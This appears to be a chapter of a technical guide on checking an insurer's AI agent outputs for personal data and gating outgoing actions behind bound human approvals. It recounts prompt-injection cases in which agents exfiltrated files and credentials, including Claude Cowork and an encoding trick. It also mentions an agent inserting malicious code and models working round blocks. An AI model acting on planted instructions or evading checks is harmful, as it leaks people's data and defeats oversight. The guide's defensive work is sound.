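That is nearly 60 messages and files per agent, far too many for a person to follow as they appear. In July, OpenAI apparently did not promptly connect its agents' activity to the intrusion at another company. Separate records for each agent would make that connection hard to see. One agent's record might show that it posted a message, and another's that it read some text and then changed course. An investigator can link the two only if both records identify the message, for example by its hash, so the provenance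 of a model's input has to include what other agents wrote.

During an evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. The insurer could get a similar benefit from one simple alert. As soon as the gateway writes e-203, the security team should receive notice of the blocked attempt to send personal data to an unknown address, along with the identifiers of the two calls before it.

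## Checking responses for sensitive data before they leave

The gateway blocked e-203 because the message contained personal data and was going to an unknown address. To apply such a rule, the insurer needs software that recognises personal data in whatever the agent is about to send. The insurer also needs to know every route the agent can use to send data, because a check on e-mail won't catch an upload.

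### What counts as a response

A response is anything that carries data out of the pipeline. This includes chat answers, e-mails, uploads, web requests and any tool argument that ends up outside the company. For example, if the agent types a claimant's name into a web search, the search provider receives the name.

The file leak in Anthropic's Claude Cowork shows why the definition has to be this broad. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security company PromptArmor in January 2026, describes a demonstration the company ran two days after Cowork's release. A user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, uploaded a document that contained a hidden instruction, and asked for an analysis. Cowork followed the instruction and uploaded a loan estimate from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The estimate contained financial figures and partial US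 social security numbers. Cowork did not ask for human approval at any point.

Cowork checked the destination of outgoing traffic. Its code ran in a virtual machine that could reach only approved internet domains. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's own domain had to be approved because the product can't work without it. The file was sent to that domain, so the check let it through.

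A scan of the chat answer would not have caught the leak either, because the loan estimate was never in it. A check had to inspect the upload request itself, either for the file's contents or for the account that would receive it. Anthropic chose to check the account, and a proxy inside the virtual machine now forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so an upload to somebody else's account fails. Anthropic concludes that approving a domain means approving every function reachable through it.

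The repair took some time. PromptArmor writes that the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that an update to the virtual machine was under way. The new proxy closes this route but doesn't stop the same file from leaving through a connected mail account.

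Even a message to the user's own inbox can leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how Microsoft's agent could e-mail its own user without approval. If the message included an image stored on an outside server, the request to load the image when the user opened the message could carry data to the attacker, including download links to the user's files that worked for anyone who had them. A scanner that looks for account numbers would miss these links. The gateway should therefore strip outside images from messages and treat a link to a file like the file itself.

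The gateway can run this check on every tool call. Chat answers don't pass through a tool, so the harness has to hold each one for the same check, and the user can no longer watch the answer appear word by word.

Some checks screen what enters the model rather than what leaves it. *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) describes inference hooks, which Anthropic introduced in August 2026. They let customers send every prompt and tool result to their own security server, and the model receives the text only if the server allows it. The insurer could use this to keep bank details away from the model, but an agent that has legitimately read a file can still send it to the wrong person.

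### Patterns and checksums

The simplest way to find an account number is to search for text in its format. A German IBAN, for example, is "DE" followed by 20 digits. To test the check digits, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1.

A random string of the right shape passes this test about one time in 97. Payment cards use a weaker test, the Luhn algorithm, which one random number in ten passes. If a delivery list contains 5,000 16-digit tracking numbers, about 500 will look like valid card numbers unless the program also checks which prefixes card issuers use.

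Researchers describe a detector's accuracy with two numbers. Recall is the share of sensitive items that it finds, which is another name for the catch rate. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Many papers combine them into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Patterns do very well on values with a rigid format. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rules scored an F1 of 100 per cent on e-mail addresses, 95.5 on bank cards and 88 on Russian tax numbers. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested Presidio, a widely used open-source detector that combines patterns with a trained model for names and places. It found every social security number and IP address in both tidy and messy text, but its recall for credit cards fell from 0.90 in tidy text to 0.70 in messy text.

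Detection is much worse when somebody writes only part of a value or disguises it. On the *REDACT* (2026) test set, Presidio found 2 per cent of partial mentions and 7 per cent of obfuscated ones. Such a detector would probably miss the partial social security numbers in the Cowork demonstration. A checksum makes this worse, since it can only confirm a complete number and will discard one with a typing error.

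Patterns also raise false alarms in text full of numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured Presidio's precision at 0.254 on tutoring conversations; the software flagged ordinary numbers as identifiers. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), only about half of the date-of-birth flags were correct, because every date was flagged. An insurer should expect similar false alarms, since its letters contain many dates and amounts.

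### Trained recognisers

A trained recogniser is a model trained on labelled examples to mark each word as part of a name, an address or an account number, or as none of these. It uses the surrounding words, so it can find values that have no fixed format, but it can also fail in ways that pattern matching can't.

Zafar and Nowaczyk compared Presidio with a small general language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they prompted to list the personal data in a text. They used 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typing errors, missing punctuation or mixed languages, all built from templates and invented values. The language model had the best overall score, but its recall for place names fell from 0.938 on tidy text to 0.471 on messy text. It labelled nearly half the credit card numbers as social security numbers, and its output for 14 texts was unreadable. A pipeline should record unreadable output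 as "could not inspect" and hold the message.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a model built for this task, small enough to run on a company's own computers. OpenAI reports 94 per cent precision and 98 per cent recall on the PII-Masking-300k test set. Uppala (2026) tested the model independently in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the kind of text. *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several public test sets, gives the lowest figures for Presidio.

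| Detector | Test set | Tested by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Tidy text | Zafar and Nowaczyk | 0.755 | 0.893 |
| Presidio | Messy text | Zafar and Nowaczyk | 0.744 | 0.780 |
| Presidio | PIIBench | *PIIBench* | 0.152 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Messy text | Zafar and Nowaczyk | 0.920 | 0.787 |
| Privacy Filter | PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI | 0.940 | 0.980 |
| Privacy Filter | AI4Privacy | Uppala | 0.862 | 0.849 |
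| Privacy Filter | Gretel, English financial text | Uppala | 0.638 | 0.490 |
| Privacy Filter | SPY, medical text | Uppala | 0.324 | 0.818 |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests count success differently. Zafar and Nowaczyk count a flag as correct if it overlaps the right words, while *PIIBench* requires exactly the right words and the right category. Overlap is enough for raising an alarm but, as Zafar and Nowaczyk acknowledge, too lenient for redaction, because a detector that finds half an address leaves the other half in the message.

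The low precision on SPY is partly an artefact of its labels, which cover only data about the author of each text. Correctly detecting somebody else's telephone number therefore counts as a false alarm. *GLiNER Guard* reports no precision on SPY for this reason.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) shows that a detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the labels used to score it. Hsu and Berlin ran their own detector on AI4Privacy and scored the same output against two sets of labels. Recall for social security numbers was 0.923 under their new labels and 0.237 under the original ones. The original labels mark many strings as identifiers without supporting context, such as a "passport number" in a sentence that never mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin work for Cisco and wrote the definitions behind the new labels, which favours their detector,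 but two language models from other companies also chose the new labels in about 70 per cent of a sample of cases where the two sets disagreed.

The figures for bank accounts matter most to the insurer, but they are limited. Hsu and Berlin's detector covers 12 kinds of identifier, but they could compare it with other detectors on only nine, which did not include bank account numbers. In Uppala's test on financial text, Privacy Filter had an F1 of only 0.389 for account numbers. A checksum is a better way to detect a complete IBAN.

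The insurer can learn more from labelling a few hundred of its own old replies by hand than from any of these test sets. The labels can also improve a detector. An older language model that Uppala trained on 500 examples of financial text reached an F1 of 0.676, compared with 0.554 for Privacy Filter without such training.

### Matching against known records

The insurer already has its customers' account numbers, so it can also search outgoing messages for those exact values. After removing spaces and other differences in notation, the gateway can store a hash of each account number, hash every candidate number in the message and look for a match. It doesn't need a readable copy of the customer database.

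A plain SHA-256 hash does little to protect an account number. Account numbers at a given German bank have at most ten digits, so a modern graphics card can hash all ten billion possibilities within a minute. The insurer should use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation, and store the secret where the agent cannot read it.

A match on an account number is nearly always correct, but a match on a common surname or a date of birth is weak evidence, so a sensible rule requires two values from the same row, such as a name and an account number. The method misses anyone whose record isn't in the database yet, which at first includes all 1,200 people in claims.csv. Intake can fix this by adding the values from each table it receives.

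Exact matching also misses fragments and descriptions. *MCPHunt* (2026) planted known values in test systems and used exact matching to check whether agents carried them between systems. A language model then read the outgoing traffic that exact matching had passed as clean and reported some disclosure in 8 per cent of cases. The paper warns that this is not a miss rate, because one model made all the judgements and nobody established the true answers. The result still suggests that exact matching misses disclosures often enough to matter.

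### Summaries, paraphrases and inherited labels

Suppose the insurer has a medical report on Maria Keller, the only baker in a village of 300 people. An agent summarises it as "The village baker will need a second hip operation before she can work again." Any neighbour would know who the patient is, but the sentence contains no name, number, date or address. Pattern matching, a search for known records and a recogniser trained to mark names and numbers would therefore all fail to flag it.

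Encoding also hides credentials from a scanner that searches for patterns, because the encoded text no longer matches them. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a ready-made prompt. One step asked Claude to read stored credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats.

An inherited label catches both cases because it doesn't depend on the wording. Intake labels each file based on the sender's marking, the folder it came from or a scan of its contents. Every text that the pipeline derives from the file then gets the strictest label among its sources. The pipeline can trace those sources through the hashes that already link a file to its chunks, summaries and replies. The sentence about the baker inherits the "medical" label from the report.

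The cost is over-labelling. If the agent reads the medical report and then writes "Thank you, we have received your file", that message inherits the same label. The problem grows with the number of files in a session. If 5 per cent of files have a strict label and the agent reads ten unrelated files, the chance that at least one of them is strict is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

With 30 files, it is 79 per cent. After a few hours of mixed work, almost everything the agent writes would be labelled "confidential", and employees would learn to ignore the label.

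Starting a new session for each task keeps each task's labels separate. Ordinary software can also calculate totals from a table and give the agent only the totals, with a lower label that somebody has approved for that calculation. Neither measure helps if the file had no label at the start, or if the agent can reach it through a tool that the harness doesn't track.

Labels and detectors work best together. When a response has a strict label but the detectors find nothing, the pipeline could send it without review to people who are allowed to read the source file. A person should review it before it goes to anyone else.

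### How many flags are right

Suppose a check examines 10,000 responses, of which 1 per cent are sensitive. It catches 95 per cent of the sensitive responses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are correct, about one in three. Harmless responses outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more flags than catching nearly all the sensitive ones.

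Precision therefore depends on the share of responses that are sensitive as well as on the detector. If half of the 10,000 responses were sensitive, the same check would raise 4,750 correct flags and 100 false ones, a precision of 98 per cent. Test sets for personal data usually contain a higher share of it than ordinary mail does, so a vendor's precision figure will often be too high for ordinary mail. The insurer should ask for the false-positive rate on harmless messages.

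*The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through links in text messages, reports a high rate of false alarms. A language model flagged 1,916 cases of personal data on web pages, and reviewers confirmed 553, or 29 per cent. In the data that pages exchanged in the background, they confirmed 148 of 1,958 flags, or 8 per cent. The model often flagged public company contact details, despite instructions to ignore them. A model checking an insurer's replies could make the same mistake with the signature block at the bottom of each.

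Hsu and Berlin set a much stricter limit, tuning each detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. In the example above, that rate would cut the false flags from 198 to about 10, and about 90 per cent of flags would be correct if recall stayed at 95 per cent. But the limit applies to each kind of identifier separately. A detector that looks for 12 kinds could wrongly flag up to 1.2 per cent of messages in total, which would lower the share of correct flags to about 44 per cent.

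Adding a second check on the flagged messages is often easier than improving the first one. Hsu and Berlin suggest running a small, fast model on everything and a more expensive one on whatever it flags. If the second check dropped 90 per cent of the false flags and 2 per cent of the correct ones, about 113 flags would remain, 93 of them correct. These rates are assumptions, and two detectors trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. The second check also can't recover the five sensitive messages that the first one missed.

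Random sampling would seldom find those five, since a sample of 500 unflagged messages would contain 0.25 of them on average. The insurer can measure misses better by sending invented customer records through the pipeline and counting how many the check stops. To measure false flags, it can use the shadow mode in Anthropic's inference hooks, which runs the check without enforcing the result.

### Choosing an outcome

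A flag means the response may contain sensitive data. As with files, the outcome also depends on where the response is going and whose authority the agent is acting under.

The gateway has the usual four options: allow, redact, escalate and block. For messages, it can also remove some recipients and send the message to the rest. The table shows reasonable starting rules for an insurer, though they are a matter of judgement.

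| Data | Recipient | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's claim | That customer, at a verified address | The employee who handles the claim asked | Allow |
| Names that the recipient doesn't need | A known supplier | An employee asked | Redact |
| Details of a supplier's own claims | The supplier, with an unrelated address in copy | An employee asked | Narrow the recipients |
| Account numbers of many people | A known supplier | An employee asked | Escalate |
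| Any personal data | An address that appears only in a received file | None | Block |
| Passwords and access keys | Anyone outside | Any | Block |

The agent should never have more authority than the employee it works for, and a received document has no authority. The last row applies even to an employee's request, because the employee in Anthropic's exercise had been deceived.

These rules depend on the detector choosing the right category, and detectors often choose the wrong one. In Hsu and Berlin's example, one rival detector labelled a credit card number in a German message as a telephone number, and another labelled it as a tax number. If the insurer blocks card numbers but only counts telephone numbers, the first mistake lets the card number through. It is safer to apply the same rule to categories that a detector regularly confuses.

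Redaction requires a much more reliable detector than blocking does. Suppose a message contains 20 account numbers and the detector has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If its misses are independent, it will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to block the message. Redaction requires finding all 20, and the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. In practice, misses tend to come in groups, because a detector that can't read an unusual format will fail on a whole column of it. For a table, the gateway should remove the column instead of searching for each value.

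Redaction can also remove information the recipient needs. OpenAI illustrates Privacy Filter with an e-mail about a product launch. The filter masks the names and telephone number, but also the project file number, which it labels as an account number, and the launch date, so the recipient can't tell when the launch is. After redacting, the gateway should recheck the redacted version, including any hidden text or earlier edits left in an office document.

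An agent could get a blocked message past the next check by spelling out the digits as words. Anthropic reports that more capable models are better at finding ways round restrictions that block their goals. The reply to the agent can therefore be as short as "not permitted", with the details sent only to the employee, and a person should review the next outgoing call in that session.

### When a person should decide

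Under the escalation rule, a person should decide only when they have information that the software lacks. This is usually the case in four situations involving outgoing mail.

A new outside recipient is the most common case in which no list can confirm that an address is right. If an employee asks the agent to send a claim to a lawyer the insurer has never written to, the employee can phone the lawyer's office to check the address. An address one letter away from a known one needs special care, because criminals deliberately register such addresses.

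A person should approve responses that contain bulk records, because a leak does more harm when it affects more people. An insurer might require approval for any message with records on more than ten people. An agent could still send all 1,200 rows of claims.csv in 120 messages of ten, so the gateway also has to count across messages, using a daily total for each recipient.

Labels can also conflict. A file marked "public" may contain what looks like a list of bank accounts, or a reply may draw on two files whose owners have set different rules. The software can apply the stricter label for now, but only someone responsible for the data can say which label is wrong.

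The last situation is a claimed exception, such as "the legal department has approved this transfer". Software can detect the claim but can't verify it. If the claim comes from a received file, the gateway should ignore it and may treat it as a sign of prompt injection. If it comes from an employee, someone should check with the legal department, and the record should name the person who confirmed the approval.

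OpenAI likewise advises human review in legal, medical and financial work. At an insurer, that could mean reviewing nearly every message, so the advice is useful only with narrower conditions like these.

### What the decision record keeps

For each response it checks, the gateway should record the versions of the rules and detectors, the category of data, its location in the response, the recipient, the outcome and the reason. Detector versions matter because a new version may flag different things.

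The record of a check should not repeat the sensitive data it found. An entry such as "blocked: IBAN" followed by the IBAN itself puts another copy of the protected data in the log. The type and location, such as "IBAN, attachment 1, column 4, rows 1 to 1,200", are enough for an investigator who has permission to open the stored attachment.

The gateway needs to record allowed responses as well. If a customer complains about a leak, the insurer must be able to tell whether the check examined the message and found nothing, could not read an encrypted attachment, or never ran, because each case needs a different fix.

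The reason given in each entry should name the condition that decided the case, such as "recipient not in the supplier register", so that a person can verify or correct it. "Policy violation" is too vague because it would fit every entry.

### The reply to the supplier

After the message is blocked, the insurer restarts the task in a new session without notes.docx. The agent drafts a reply to the supplier, confirming that the table and the invoice have arrived, pointing out that the entries for three named people lack a claim date, and promising a phone call about the photographs. The supplier's original message was copied to an outside address, and the agent copies the reply to that address too.

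The IBAN pattern finds nothing, because intake removed the account numbers from the agent's copy of the table. The recogniser marks the three names and the supplier's switchboard number, which the rules allow as a company contact. The check against known records shows that the names match entries in claims.csv. The draft also inherits the label "personal data", because the agent wrote it after reading that table.

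The real supplier already has the names but doesn't need them in the reply, because it can find the entries in its own copy by row number. The gateway replaces the names with row numbers and removes the copied address, which no one at the insurer has written to before.

The gateway still escalates the draft and holds it for a person to review, because notes.docx contained a hidden instruction and no scan can show who controls the supplier's mailbox.

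| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | e-231 |
| Rule version | 28 September |
| Data category | Names of three people; inherited label "personal data" from 3e90 |
| Location | Message body, lines 4 to 6 |
| Recipient | Supplier's registered address; one copied address removed |
| Outcome | Names redacted, recipients narrowed, then escalated |
| Reason | Row numbers are sufficient; copied address unknown; source message contained a hidden instruction |
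| Message hash | b82d as drafted, 5f14 as redacted |

The claims manager receives the redacted version with the reason for the escalation. She calls the supplier on the number in the insurer's own files, and the message stays at the gateway until she decides.

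## Pausing for approval and resuming safely

The redacted reply waits at the gateway while the claims manager phones the supplier. Her decision only has effect if the pipeline can't send the message before she decides, and if any message it sends afterwards is the one she saw.

### From proposal to confirmation

A held call passes through several states, and the gateway records each change as a separate event.

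| State | What has happened | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has written the call | Pending, if a rule escalates it |
| Pending | The gateway has saved the call and notified a reviewer | Approved, refused, expired or void |
| Approved | A named person has accepted this exact call | Executed, expired or void |
| Refused | A named person has rejected the call | – |
| Expired | Nobody decided in time, or the approval went unused for too long | – |
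| Void | The call or an attached file changed | – |
| Executed | The gateway has used up the approval and passed the call to the tool | Confirmed |
| Confirmed | The mail server has accepted the message | – |

A refused, expired or void request never goes back to pending. If the task still needs the message, the agent has to propose a new call, which gets its own event number and review.

The gateway should mark an approval as used just before it runs the tool. If it waited until the tool had finished, a crash during sending could leave a valid approval for a message that had already gone out. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for agents that follows this order and doesn't restore the approval if the tool fails. The manager may therefore have to review a message again after a brief mail server failure, but otherwise the supplier might get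 the same message twice.

### Keeping the pause outside the model

The gateway should hold any call to send something until a person approves it, and only the gateway should have the password for the mail account, so that the agent can't send mail without going through it. A model instructed to ask a person before sending anything would probably comply most of the time, but someone could hide a sentence in a document claiming that the manager had already agreed, and the model might then send without asking.

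In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested an approval gate in an assistant for operators of the Greek electricity transmission network. The model could propose calls to nine tools, and a software layer outside the model held calls to three of them until an operator approved. Across 1,416 runs with four language models, no held call ran without approval. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model executed the action in all 45 runs that required approval. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

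This is good evidence that the restraint came from the layer and not from the model, but weaker evidence that the layer would withstand attacks. Only two of the 118 tasks tested whether a claim of authority could get past the gate, only one tested whether an approval that had already been used could be reused, and the researchers assumed that nobody could tamper with the layer. The 1,416 runs also repeat the same 118 tasks, so they are not independent trials.

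Some agents write a program that calls several tools instead of requesting each call separately. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the generated code for sensitive tools and waits for approval before running it. A scan could miss a tool whose name the program builds at runtime, so the gateway should still check each call as it arrives.

### Saving a task and resuming it

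A review can take hours, and a server may restart in the meantime, so agent frameworks save the task and stop. LangChain's documentation for LangGraph calls this an interrupt. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes the same function in the OpenAI Agents SDK, and Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* covers the Microsoft Agent Framework. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PermissionBridge, the approval component of an open-source system for personal agents.

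| Framework | What it saves | How the task resumes |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The state of the task, under a thread ID | The application sends a value with the same ID, and the interrupted step starts again from its beginning |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A "RunState" with the pending calls and any decisions so far | The application marks each call as approved or rejected and passes the RunState back |
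| Microsoft Agent Framework workflows | A checkpoint that includes pending requests | The restored workflow issues the requests again, and the application answers them |
| PermissionBridge | The tool's name, its arguments and a rationale, under a request number | The bridge matches the answer to the waiting agent by that number |

LangGraph resumes a paused step by restarting it from the beginning, which can repeat actions taken before the pause. If a step sends a receipt and then pauses for approval of a letter, resuming it sends the receipt again. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step.

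The OpenAI SDK can turn the saved state into text, which an application can keep in a file or database. The text may include names from claims.csv, because it holds the application's context. It also holds the approvals, so someone who can edit it may be able to add one. The insurer should keep it where the agent can't write. Updating the agent can also cause problems for paused tasks, so OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each one and keeping the old SDK version installed for tasks that need it. An insurer whose requests expire within a day could instead wait until none are pending before updating.

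Programs around the agent must also recognise a pause. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that an interrupted run may have no final output because it hasn't finished. *Interrupts* describes how AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, ends the first run with an "interrupt" outcome and starts a new run with the person's answer. Software that treated every ended run as finished could report to an employee that a held message had been sent.

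The value that restarts a task still can't be trusted as an approval. If a separate system handles approvals, LangChain recommends looking up the decision there and treating the value only as a sign that the operator has come back. This suits the insurer, whose framework can handle the pause while the gateway stores the decisions.

### A file that changes after approval

The supplier confirms by telephone that it sent the archive, and the manager approves the reply. That afternoon, an employee asks the agent to send the claims table to a loss adjuster, an outside firm that inspects damage for the insurer. The gateway holds this call, e-247, because the table concerns more than ten people. The attachment is the agent's copy of claims.csv, without account numbers.

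Suppose the approval covers only the tool, the recipient and the file name. The times are in UTC.

| Time | Event | Hash of claims.csv in the agent's folder |
|---|---|---|
| 13:02 | The gateway scans the attachment and holds the call | 3e90 |
| 13:18 | The manager approves, but the mail server is down | 3e90 |
| 13:24 | A colleague restores a folder and writes the original table over the copy | c07a |
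| 13:30 | The mail server is back, and the gateway sends claims.csv | c07a |

The adjuster receives the account numbers of 1,200 people. Nobody attacked the insurer, and the manager made no mistake. The approval and the message seem to match because both name claims.csv, but an investigator who compares the hashes finds that the files differ.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes storing the complete call and resuming from that copy so that its parameters can't change. This doesn't protect the file, because the saved parameter is only the text "claims.csv", which is still the same at 13:30 even if the file's contents have changed. The proposal also lets the agent work on other tasks while a request is pending, which saves time but means the agent itself could change the file.

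Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents*, built 66 tasks to study it. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only one other paper on the subject, on web-browsing agents. There is too little research to estimate how often this happens in offices, but human review lengthens the gap between check and use from seconds to hours.

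### Binding the approval to what the manager saw

The gateway can close most of the gap by computing one hash over everything that matters:

approval hash = SHA-256(tool and version, sending account, recipients, subject, body, attachment hashes, user, session)

It has to write these fields in a fixed order and notation, because an extra space would change the hash. It computes the hash when it prepares the manager's screen. If it waited until she clicked "approve", it would miss any change made to the file while she was reading.

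Just before sending, the gateway computes the hash again. At 13:30 the attachment hash is c07a instead of 3e90, so the gateway marks the approval as void and sends nothing. For this final check, it must read the attachment only once and send the bytes it hashed. If the mail tool opened the file again, the file could have changed since the gateway hashed it.

The gateway could avoid voiding the approval by making its own copy at 13:02 and sending that. This is safe for the account numbers, but if the new version was a correction, the adjuster would get outdated figures. It is better to tell the manager that the file has changed and let her decide which version to send.

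Anyone who knows the fields can compute the hash, so it doesn't prove that a person approved anything. The gateway needs its own list of approvals, which the agent cannot edit. In Mylonas and colleagues' system, each approval token is tied to a user, a session, a tool and its arguments, and can be used only once. Several copies of the program can run at the same time, so the system lets only one of them claim a token, even if two try at once.

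Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues go further by rejecting an old approval if the agent has produced the text again, even if every character is the same. This ensures that the approved text also has the approved origin, which a hash of the text alone can't show. For the insurer, it seems enough to check that the bytes, recipient and session are the same. The researchers' proofs don't cover the reviewer's judgement. The software checks that an approval exists and allows it to be used only once, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer was careful.

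Some changes made after approval leave the hash the same. For example, someone can add a member to a mailing list that will receive the message, or edit a shared document that the message links to. Before it asks for approval, the gateway can replace the list with its current members and the link with a copy of the document.

Circumstances can also change: the security team might remove the adjuster from the register at 13:25 after learning that criminals control its mailbox. The gateway should therefore check the call against its current rules again before sending it, and an approval should never override a rule that blocks the call.

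Requests also need time limits. Mylonas and colleagues use a default of five minutes, which is reasonable for an operator already at the screen but too short for a manager who has to phone someone. The insurer could allow four working hours to make a decision and 15 minutes to use an approval, though these values are a matter of judgement.

### What the reviewer sees

The manager needs enough information to decide without reading logs. For e-247, the screen could show these invented entries.

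| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send one e-mail with one attachment | Tool call |
| Recipient | The adjuster's full address, registered since 2023 | Tool call and register |
| Data category | Names and claim dates of 1,200 people, no account numbers | Content check |
| Source | Copy of claims.csv from supplier_claims.zip, requested by employee 0417 | File and task records |
| Rule | More than ten people in one message | Gateway |
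| Consequence | The adjuster keeps a copy that the insurer can't recall | Fixed text for this tool |

Ordinary software writes every entry. If the agent described the request itself, it might write "Send the usual update to our adjuster", which sounds harmless even if a hidden instruction has changed the address. Mylonas and colleagues apply the same principle to figures. Their model can refer to a result only by an identifier, and the software inserts the number. Without this layer, the system's calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2 per cent of the model's answers.

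Developers can easily show approvers too little. One example in Microsoft's tutorial prints only the name of the function that needs approval, although the arguments are also available. A manager who saw only "send_email" would have to guess what they were approving.

AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning as well as the proposed action, because the action alone gives them too little context. The reasoning can help a reviewer notice a misunderstanding, but it should appear below the recorded facts and be labeled as written by the agent.

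The screen should show the full address, because a display name can hide an unfamiliar address. For a long table, the column names, the number of rows and a few sample rows are more useful to the manager than 1,200 lines. She should also be able to open the version of the attachment that matches the recorded hash.

The manager may also want options besides approving or rejecting a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists several, such as changing a call's arguments, narrowing what the agent may do, and deferring an action until a condition holds. PermissionBridge likewise lets the user modify a request. If the manager removes a column, the message changes, so the gateway must compute a new hash and show her the final version before she approves it.

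### Who may approve and what happens when nobody answers

In many products, the person who gave the agent the task also approves its actions. That person can tell whether the agent has misunderstood the request, but may not notice that the request itself was a mistake or that a fraudster prompted it. Before personal data leaves the company, someone else who is responsible for that data should approve the transfer. The agent must not be able to choose the approver or edit the list of eligible approvers.

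The arithmetic for requiring two people follows from the insurer's earlier assumptions. One reviewer catches 80 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless ones. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers catch 96 per cent and wrongly refuse about 10 per cent. At a loss of €50,000, the second review saves an average of 0.16 × €50,000 = €8,000 per harmful message. It costs €10 in time and about €9.50 in additional wrong refusals, so it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above

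19.50 / 8,000 ≈ 0.24 per cent

It is optimistic to assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, because a reviewer who knows a colleague has approved may look less carefully. If the second reviewer catches only a fifth of what the first misses, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent. The gateway should therefore hide the first decision until the second reviewer has decided. Two approvals make most sense for large, irreversible disclosures, where the loss is far above €50,000.

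LangGraph waits indefinitely for a response by default, and AWS warns that tasks without time limits can stall when no reviewer is available. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, and normally blocking the action if nobody responds. The insurer could notify a deputy after one hour and the head of department after three, and let the request expire after four.

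Silence should not count as approval, because an attacker could then get a request through by sending it when nobody is likely to answer, such as on a Friday evening. Tallam applies the general principle that an action goes ahead only if every relevant control has explicitly allowed it. The record should still distinguish "expired" from "refused", because many expired requests point to a staffing problem, while many refusals may mean the agent is proposing bad messages.

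Refusal by default can do harm when a message is urgent, such as a reply due before a court deadline. In those cases, a shorter approval chain that ends with someone on call is better than automatic approval.

### Approval over a separate channel

If the manager could approve by typing "yes" in the agent's chat, software would have to distinguish her answer from other text in the conversation. Mylonas and colleagues avoid this by requiring a separate action on the operator's dashboard. PermissionBridge uses buttons in the Telegram conversation where the user already talks to the agent. That is convenient, but anyone who takes over the Telegram account could press the buttons.

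IBM describes a stronger design with Auth0, which sells identity services, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. A policy engine checks each action that an IBM agent proposes. If the action is risky, Auth0 sends an approval request to the responsible person over a separate channel, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The request includes details such as the amount and recipient of a payment. For the most dangerous actions, the person must also touch a YubiKey, which produces cryptographic proof that someone with the key was present.

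The page is a sales announcement and contains no test results. Its claim that the key proves who authorised an action should be read with care, because a touch shows that somebody had the key but not that they read the request. The insurer should ask whether the signature covers the approval hash. If it covers only a login, it proves that the manager was there, but not which message she approved.

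The notice can leak data if it contains the table. AWS suggests storing the details first and showing them in the protected application where the reviewer decides. If the reviewer works by e-mail, the notice can contain a link that expires after a short time.

### Single calls, plans and batches

Reviewing each call shows the manager its exact arguments but interrupts her often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, April 2026) reports that 15 of 21 production agent systems use run-time approval, and that one programming task can trigger dozens of requests. Developers therefore also let people approve several actions at once.

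| What the person approves | What the gateway can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single call | The exact message, file and recipient | Frequent interruptions |
| A plan | The permitted tools, recipients and kinds of data | The files and messages don't exist yet |
| A batch of finished calls | The exact content of every item | One bad item can hide among many good ones |

Reviewing a plan such as "read the archive, summarise it, reply to the supplier" lets the manager stop a bad idea early. She can't approve the reply at that stage because the agent writes it only after reading the files. The gateway can block any call outside the plan and still hold the final reply for review.

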